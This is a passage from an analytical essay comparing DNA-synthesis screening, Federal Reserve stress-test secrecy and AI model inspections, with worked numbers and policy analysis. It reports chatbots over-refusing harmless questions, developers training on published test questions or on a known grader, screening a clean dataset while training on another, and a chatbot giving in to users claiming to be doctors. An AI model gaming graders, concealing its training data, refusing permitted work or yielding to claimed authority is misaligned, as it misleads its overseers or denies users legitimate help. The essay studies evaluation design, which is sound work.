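SecureDNA can't list every altered version of every window, so it picks partly at random which windows to defend this way and which versions to include. In *Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening*, Gretton, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain and test the method. The "threshold" is the probability of catching an attacker who knows exactly how well every altered version works but doesn't know which windows and versions are on the list.

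An attacker who knew the list could plan around it. One who doesn't know it has to make changes everywhere, and every change might ruin the result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that changing one window has a 5% chance of disabling a virus. Changing ten known windows would leave a 60% chance that it still worked. Changing 200 windows, because any of them might be defended, would leave a chance of

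0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 28,000. The attacker also can't tell how much to change each window. As MIT Media Lab's *Secure DNA* explains, the random choice of versions forces attackers to "guess high".

Inspectors of training runs also choose at random which segments to check, but they can wait until the developer has committed to its records. SecureDNA has to choose before the order arrives and use the same choice for every customer until the next update, so its list has to stay secret for much longer than an inspector's sample of training segments.

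The researchers tested the method on M13, a virus that infects bacteria and is harmless to people. One team defended nine windows with a million altered versions each. A second team attacked each window up to 21,000 times by building altered versions in the laboratory and measuring how well the virus still replicated. In early results from Gretton's thesis, the list caught 92% of working versions at the best-defended window and 40% to 50% at most of the others.

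An attacker would have to get past all nine windows, and the thesis puts the chance of stopping one at 99.96%. This is roughly what the separate results imply. If one window misses 8% of attacks and each of the other eight misses 55%, the share that gets past all nine is

0.08 × 0.55⁸ ≈ 0.0007,

so the list would stop about 99.93%. But the researchers measured the effects of changes separately, so the combined figure assumes that these can be put together by calculation.

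Gretton and colleagues estimate that screening with a larger test list covering regulated pathogens would block 99.999% of working attacks. This estimate requires a bigger extrapolation, from a bacterial virus to organisms that infect people. But it also assumes an attacker who knows perfectly which changes are safe to make, which nobody does. Better AI design tools would bring real attackers closer to that knowledge, and Baum and colleagues expect such tools to weaken screening gradually.

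### Speed and false alarms

Screening an order takes less time than loading most web pages. One processor thread on the company's side handles about 1,100 letters of DNA per second. In one demonstration, a customer screened 40 million letters in under ten minutes for 61 cents. Baum and colleagues estimate that the central servers would cost $15,000 to $30,000 a year to run. They say the current hardware can screen more than 4 trillion letters a year, enough for the world's projected orders through 2029.

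To count false alarms, the researchers screened more than 150,000 sequences, totaling 67 million letters, that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. The system would have refused 0.272% of them, or about 400. Thirty of these refusals, about one in 14, were mistakes. All 30 came from related viruses or deliberately made mutants that were missing from GenBank, a public collection of known sequences. The researchers expect the system to wrongly refuse about four sequences a day worldwide at current rates of DNA production.

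The curators use GenBank to remove harmless windows from the list, so the lack of false alarms on GenBank sequences mainly confirms that the removal worked. The system also caught every controlled sequence among the orders, but these came from ordinary customers, so the result provides little evidence of how it would do against someone trying to evade it.

Most orders that are correctly refused would probably come from laboratories with a good reason to study the hazard. Such a laboratory can avoid refusal by attaching an exemption token, a digital certificate in which its biosafety officer lists the hazards it may order. The researchers expect about 50 legitimate requests of this kind a day.

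### Publishing a gap in the screening

A secret list is of limited use if everyone knows what kinds of sequence the software misses. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025) tested whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that companies' screening software no longer recognised them. The study was done entirely in computer simulation, and the software missed thousands of the redesigned versions.

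The first signs had come in 2023. Before a workshop that October, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann worked with the biochemist David Baker to redesign a known toxin using AI. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

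Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how a team worked discreetly with others in the field for ten months to develop a software patch, and distributed it to DNA companies around the world before the study came out.

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, The Tech reports. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. The solution was tiered access, which *Science* had never used before. The paper is public, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls the sensitive material.

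Researchers who want that material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it, as Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it could be, from low-risk summaries to critical software, so a researcher who needs only a summary can get it without receiving the rest.

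This seems a reasonable compromise, though it makes the committee responsible for deciding who may check the findings. It also depended on the cooperation of the DNA companies, which ran the faulty software, wanted to fix it and could receive the patch in confidence. If an AI inspector found that its search for banned training data missed certain kinds of rewording, it couldn't safely tell the developers who might exploit the gap, even if they ran the search on their own computers. It would have to share the details with other inspectors and vetted outside researchers, and keep the repair secret where possible.

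### Searching training data in the same way

Blinded matching and split keys would both be useful in a search for stolen medical records. With plain fingerprints, the inspector can search privately only if the developer gives up some privacy. Splitting a key among several servers avoids this trade-off. Both sides' fingerprints of the same record still match, but testing a new guess, such as whether the developer trained on a particular book, requires the key servers, which can count and refuse requests. In an international agreement, rival countries could each hold a share of the key.

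In private set intersection, by contrast, each side holds its own secret key and has to take part in the exchange. With SecureDNA's design, an inspector could transform its list once and leave it in a database for comparison with many developers' data. Even the database's operator couldn't read the list.

The step that removes harmless windows would reduce false matches on ordinary phrases. An inspector could delete every run of words that also appears in a large collection of harmless text, leaving the distinctive parts of each medical record.

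A DNA company needs the verdict immediately to decide whether to fill an order. A search of training data could instead send its result only to the inspector, so the developer couldn't learn the list by submitting guesses. This advantage matters because query limits would be hard to enforce. A billion documents of 500 tokens each contain about 500 billion windows, if one starts at every token, and a developer could easily hide a few million guesses among them. If a token required as much work as a letter of DNA, searching those documents would take SecureDNA's entire capacity for about six weeks.

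Rewording is a much bigger problem for text than for DNA. A change to a virus's DNA can stop the virus from working, which limits the number of useful alternatives, but a medical record has no such constraint. A record with 20 places where any of three wordings would do has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible versions. AI is also making proteins easier to reword, which Microsoft studied in its Paraphrase Project.

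The other difference is who controls the input. SecureDNA is designed for companies that want to obey the rules and that screen the same sequence they manufacture. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that software alone can't stop a company determined to make a dangerous sequence. An AI developer is in effect both the customer and the manufacturer. It could submit a clean dataset for screening and train on a different one, and the screening would correctly find no matches.

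Small DNA-making machines that laboratories keep on their own benches raise the same difficulty. Baum and colleagues suggest building them with tamper-resistant hardware that won't start without a valid screening result. A device like FlexHEG could do something similar for AI chips by accepting only training data that comes with a signed screening receipt. Without such hardware, the inspector would still need commitments and reruns to check that the model was trained on the screened data.

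## Bank stress tests and the case for publishing the method

The US Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, spent years running stress tests on banks with a method it kept partly secret, and in 2026 it adopted rules for publishing that method. A stress test estimates how much each large bank would lose in an imagined recession. The United States first used stress tests in 2009, as an emergency measure to restore confidence in the banks, according to Barr (2025), *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. Michael Barr was at the Treasury then and is now a Fed governor.

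The Fed now runs the test every year. It writes a scenario for how unemployment, interest rates and other figures would move. It then feeds the scenario into its models, the formulas that turn those figures and a bank's accounts into projected losses and revenue. In an exam, the scenario would be the question and the models would be the marking scheme. The Fed has long given banks the final scenario by 15 February, months before the results, while keeping the details of the models secret. In many AI tests, by contrast, the questions are secret and the scoring method is public.

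Since 2020, the result has helped to determine how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula for the extra amount, called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends.

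Each term is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, its loans and investments with the riskier ones counted more heavily. Suppose a bank's capital falls from 12% to 9.2% in the imagined recession, and the bank plans dividends of 0.6%. Its buffer is 2.8% + 0.6% = 3.4%. With $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank has to hold $17 billion on top of the minimum. If the Fed's models overstate the fall by one percentage point, the bank has to hold an extra $5 billion, and if the models are secret, it can't tell which formula caused the error.

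### How the Fed came to publish its models

Until 2018, the Fed described its models only in broad terms. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), from 2019 it released some equations and key variables and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. It still withheld the full models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, had explained in 2016 that banks that knew everything about the models could take risks in the areas the models measured badly.

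Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still fail unexpectedly. In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would revise the test. Industry groups representing JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued it the same month, demanding more transparency and a say in the rules, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. They objected that the Fed's opaque models produced volatile results (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, sympathized with them and regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

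On 24 October 2025, the Fed published full documentation of its models and proposed to do so every year. It also proposed to invite comments on each year's scenarios and on any material change to the models. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) sets out the calendar: draft scenarios by 15 October with at least 30 days for comments, final scenarios by 15 February, and model documentation by 15 May. The Fed argued that banks would plan better, and might lend more, if they knew how much capital each line of business required.

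Barr voted against the proposal. His central objection in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) is that banks could game the test. They could move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, or buy temporary hedges that reduce losses in the test but would be hard to maintain in a real crisis. If many banks did this, they would crowd into the same assets and create a new danger for the whole system. The Fed acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate how much it would reduce capital.

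Barr also expected public comments to push the models toward lower loss estimates, because banks would object to formulas that overstated their losses and ignore those that understated them. If the comments showed that publication had been a mistake, the Fed could not undo it, because banks would already have the models.

The proposal changed the models as well as publishing them. Barr estimated the effect of three revised models at about one percentage point of capital, or $115 billion, had the Fed used them in the 2024 or 2025 test. This figure measures the effect of changing the models, not the effect of publishing them. The Fed expected a revised revenue model to offset most of it. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model relied on banks' own estimates, which they would have a reason to inflate.

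In February 2026, the Fed settled that year's scenarios after receiving only five comments on them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports that the Fed also voted to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 so that it could first take account of public views on the models. Consultation had therefore delayed updates to the buffers before any bank had gamed the test. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) dissented again, pointing out that the frozen buffers no longer reflected the banks' current risks.

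Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the June results showed the smallest fall in the banks' capital since 2020. Gaming would produce a result like this, but there are other explanations. The Fed had changed its models, and Barr considered the scenario mild. The buffers were also frozen, so a good result did not immediately lower the banks' capital requirements.

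*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The rules closely follow the proposal. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results, and it expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two imagined market shocks a year, and only the one that causes the larger loss will count. A hedge against just one shock will be much less useful, so the test will be harder to game without any of it being kept secret.

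Barr, who cast the only vote against, had suggested in 2025 that the Fed instead stop using the test results to set capital requirements (Bloomberg, *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test*, 2025). Banks would then gain less from a flattering result, so the Fed would have less need for secrecy.

### When secrecy helps and when it hurts

Both sides of this argument appear in a mathematical model by two economists. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, consider a bank that chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. They make these assumptions:

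- The bank knows ω, the value the risky asset would have in a crisis. The regulator has only an estimate s from its model, which tends to be higher when ω is higher.
- The bank gains u(ω) from the risky asset and never loses by holding it. Society gains v(ω), which is negative if ω is too low, because other people bear part of the cost when a bank gets into trouble.
- The safe asset always passes the test. The risky asset passes if s reaches a pass mark that the bank knows.
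- If the risky asset fails, the bank has to replace it with the safe one and suffers a cost c, such as a fall in its share price.

If the regulator reveals s, the bank buys the risky asset whenever s is high enough to pass, even if it knows that the asset would collapse in a crisis. If the regulator keeps s secret, the bank has to consider its chance of passing, p(ω). It buys only if

p(ω) · u(ω) − (1 − p(ω)) · c ≥ 0.

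Worse assets are less likely to pass, so the bank avoids those below some cutoff. The regulator benefits from the bank's private knowledge without seeing it. But if c is large, the cutoff may be so high that the bank also avoids assets that would be good for society.

Some invented numbers show both effects. Half of all risky assets are good and would each be worth $10 million to society. The other half are bad and would each cost society $10 million. The bank earns $4 million on each asset, good or bad. The regulator's model passes 80% of good assets and 30% of bad ones.

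If the regulator publishes its estimates, the bank buys everything that will pass. Society's average gain per asset is

0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = $2.5 million.

If the estimates are secret, the outcome depends on what the bank loses by failing:

| Bank's cost of failing | What the bank buys under secrecy | Society's gain under secrecy | Society's gain under publication |
|---|---|---|---|
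| $1 million | Good and bad assets | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $5 million | Good assets only | $4 million | $2.5 million |
| $20 million | Nothing | $0 | $2.5 million |

At a cost of $5 million, a bad asset has an expected return of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 5 = −$2.3 million, so it isn't worth the risk to the bank. At $20 million, even a good asset has an expected return of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −$0.8 million. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that if the pass mark is fixed and publication does society some good, secrecy is better until the bank becomes so cautious that the loss of good investments outweighs the benefit of avoiding bad ones.

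The regulator can also change the pass mark. Suppose an easier test passes 90% of good assets and 50% of bad ones. A bank that would lose $20 million by failing now buys good assets, since it expects to gain 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = $1.6 million, but still avoids bad ones. Society gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = $4.5 million, more than in any row of the table. According to Theorem 1 in the paper, a regulator free to choose the best pass mark always does better by hiding its estimate completely than by revealing it completely.

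This is a strong result for secrecy, but it compares only full secrecy with full disclosure. A regulator may do better by telling banks when an asset scores very well and otherwise staying silent. In the published version, Leitner and Williams (2023) add that some disclosure may be best if banks are keen to take risks or if capital shortfalls do little harm. Full disclosure can also beat full secrecy when very different banks face the same pass mark, because a test easy enough for a cautious bank may not deter a reckless one.

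### How far this applies to AI developers

An AI developer resembles the bank when it knows more than the inspector about whether it has complied. A developer knows, or can find out, whether it trained on stolen medical records, but it may not know whether its new model could help someone build a weapon. Fear of an unpredictable test can't make a developer act on knowledge it doesn't have, though it might persuade the developer to do more of its own testing.

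AI development has the same conflict of interest, since a developer can profit from a model whose risks fall mostly on other people. But the economists' model underestimates how much a developer can game a test. In their model, a bank that knows the estimate can choose a different asset, but it can't change the estimate for the asset it has. A developer that knows a test's questions can train on them, which raises the score without reducing the danger. In the example, if publication let every asset pass, society's gain would fall from $2.5 million to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. Publishing test questions can therefore do more harm than the theory suggests.

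Developers could also become too cautious. A developer that didn't know which chemistry questions an inspector considered dangerous might make its chatbot refuse harmless ones, or delay a useful product. Something similar may have happened in banking. Leitner and Williams cite work by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2016) suggesting that uncertainty about mortgage rules caused banks to lend less. A practice set would reduce the problem by letting a developer estimate its chance of passing without seeing the real questions.

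The assumption that transfers least well to AI is that the inspector can make the test easier. A regulator can lower the pass mark to let through a chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice, but it can't sensibly relax a ban on stolen records or a legal limit that somebody else has set. When the pass mark is fixed, Theorem 1 no longer applies, and whether to publish the method depends on how cautious developers become. That makes it more important to tell them clearly what the rule is.

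### What a developer can fairly ask to know

A developer needs to know the rule before it starts training, because a run that uses forbidden data may have to be thrown away. But it can obey a rule such as "Do not train on stolen medical records" without knowing which records the inspector will look for.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models. Under the article as adopted in 2024, when the Commission requests access it must state the purpose and reasons and set a deadline, but it doesn't have to disclose the test. Though this notice is fair, a dishonest developer could use the time to prepare, which gives the Commission more reason to keep its questions secret.

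Developers also have an interest in the quality of the test. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec objects that keeping stress test models confidential prevents independent checks of their accuracy, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources. An AI inspector's tests can also be flawed. OpenAI was able to find the faulty test cases in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them.

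Letting developers contest a result is harder. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 940 are safe, and the pass mark is 950. The inspector's grader wrongly marks 20 safe answers as unsafe and 20 unsafe ones as safe. The errors cancel out, so the chatbot scores 940 and correctly fails. The developer appeals against all 60 answers marked as unsafe. A reviewer corrects the 20 mistakes among them, and the chatbot passes with 960, although only 940 of its answers are safe.

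That appeal produced the wrong result even though every correction in it was right. This is the one-way pressure that Barr feared from banks' comments. The reviewer can avoid it by also rechecking the answers marked as safe, or a random sample if there are too many. The developer can appeal without seeing the questions, as long as it trusts the reviewer.

A developer that knows how a test works could sometimes improve it. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an audit by ARC, an outside evaluator now called METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic's researchers thought that if they had known more about ARC's approach, they "could have helped ARC be more successful in identifying concerning behavior". This is plausible, since the people who train a model know its behavior better than an outside evaluator does.

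But the developer can help without seeing the test. It can tell the inspector about known weaknesses, supply a version of the model without safeguards and explain how to get the best performance from it. Bucknall and colleagues prefer help to go in this direction, from developer to inspector. They accept that the inspector may waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, because they think independence is worth it. Anthropic's comments came too late for ARC's audit but would still have been useful for the next one.

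### What to publish and what to hold back

The Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an international group of government AI institutes, favours openness with exceptions in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED. The Network says evaluators should publish the purpose of a test, how they measured and scored the answers, which version of the model they used, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold dangerous material, methods for getting round safeguards, and questions that could end up in training data. Instead of publishing hazardous questions, they can describe how they wrote and checked them, perhaps with some invented examples.

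This division is sensible for most safety tests. A reader can judge whether the inspector measured the right thing, and a developer can't memorise questions it has never seen. But the guidance goes rather far on scoring. If another language model grades the answers, evaluators would have to specify the model and the instructions they gave it. A developer could then run the same grader itself and train a chatbot to give answers the grader scores highly, even where those scores are wrong. An inspector who expects developers to game the test could publish the criteria and show the exact grader only to a trusted reviewer.

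The network recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who may need to know about specific weaknesses to fix them. A regulator that suspects a developer of cheating would instead want to give other inspectors more detail than the developer. An inspector can meet both needs by describing a weakness to the developer in general terms, such as "the chatbot gives in when users claim to be doctors", and withholding the prompts that revealed it.

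The guidance warns that developers can use published questions to generate large amounts of similar training data, so an inspector has to withhold a large share of the test to reduce the risk substantially. A small hidden set, such as FrontierMath's 50-problem holdout, can also miss moderate memorisation.

An inspector can publish a test after its last use. Outsiders can then look for mistakes, and a developer can contest an old result with the full evidence. If the inspector sent out a commitment to the questions and scoring rules beforehand, everyone can also confirm that the inspector didn't change them after seeing the answers.

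How long an inspector waits to publish a test determines much of its cost per inspection. Suppose a test has 12,000 questions, and each costs $50 to write and check, for a total of $600,000. If the inspector publishes the test after one inspection, the full $600,000 goes toward that inspection. If the inspector uses it for 20 inspections first, the cost falls to $30,000 each, but a developer that fails the first inspection may wait years to see why. An independent appeal would make that wait easier to accept.

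Delaying publication does little to protect a method that the inspector plans to reuse. If the Fed had published its models only after each year's test, banks would still have learned most of what they needed for the next one.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an outside body could accredit inspectors who meet a quality standard. They see an early form of this in Article 92(2) of the AI Act, under which the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. The standard could cover an inspector's skills, security and financial ties, and the public could read it without seeing any test. But accreditation would not check each test question, and a competent inspector can still write a bad one.

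A third party who reads the secret test can catch bad questions. Rajore and colleagues proposed a version that takes less work, in which an auditor opens 100 random questions. Bucknall and colleagues also discuss a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and passes on only what each side needs. The intermediary could also hear appeals. Developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on an unbiased person, which may be difficult when most experts have worked for one side or the other.

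Every additional reader could also leak the test. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak with ten readers is almost 10%. An inspector can limit this risk by giving each reviewer a different random part of the test and letting only a few people see all of it. Where the choice is unclear, Barr's point about the Fed's models is a reason to start with less disclosure. An inspector can publish more the next year if it has kept too much secret, but it has to replace any questions it publishes.
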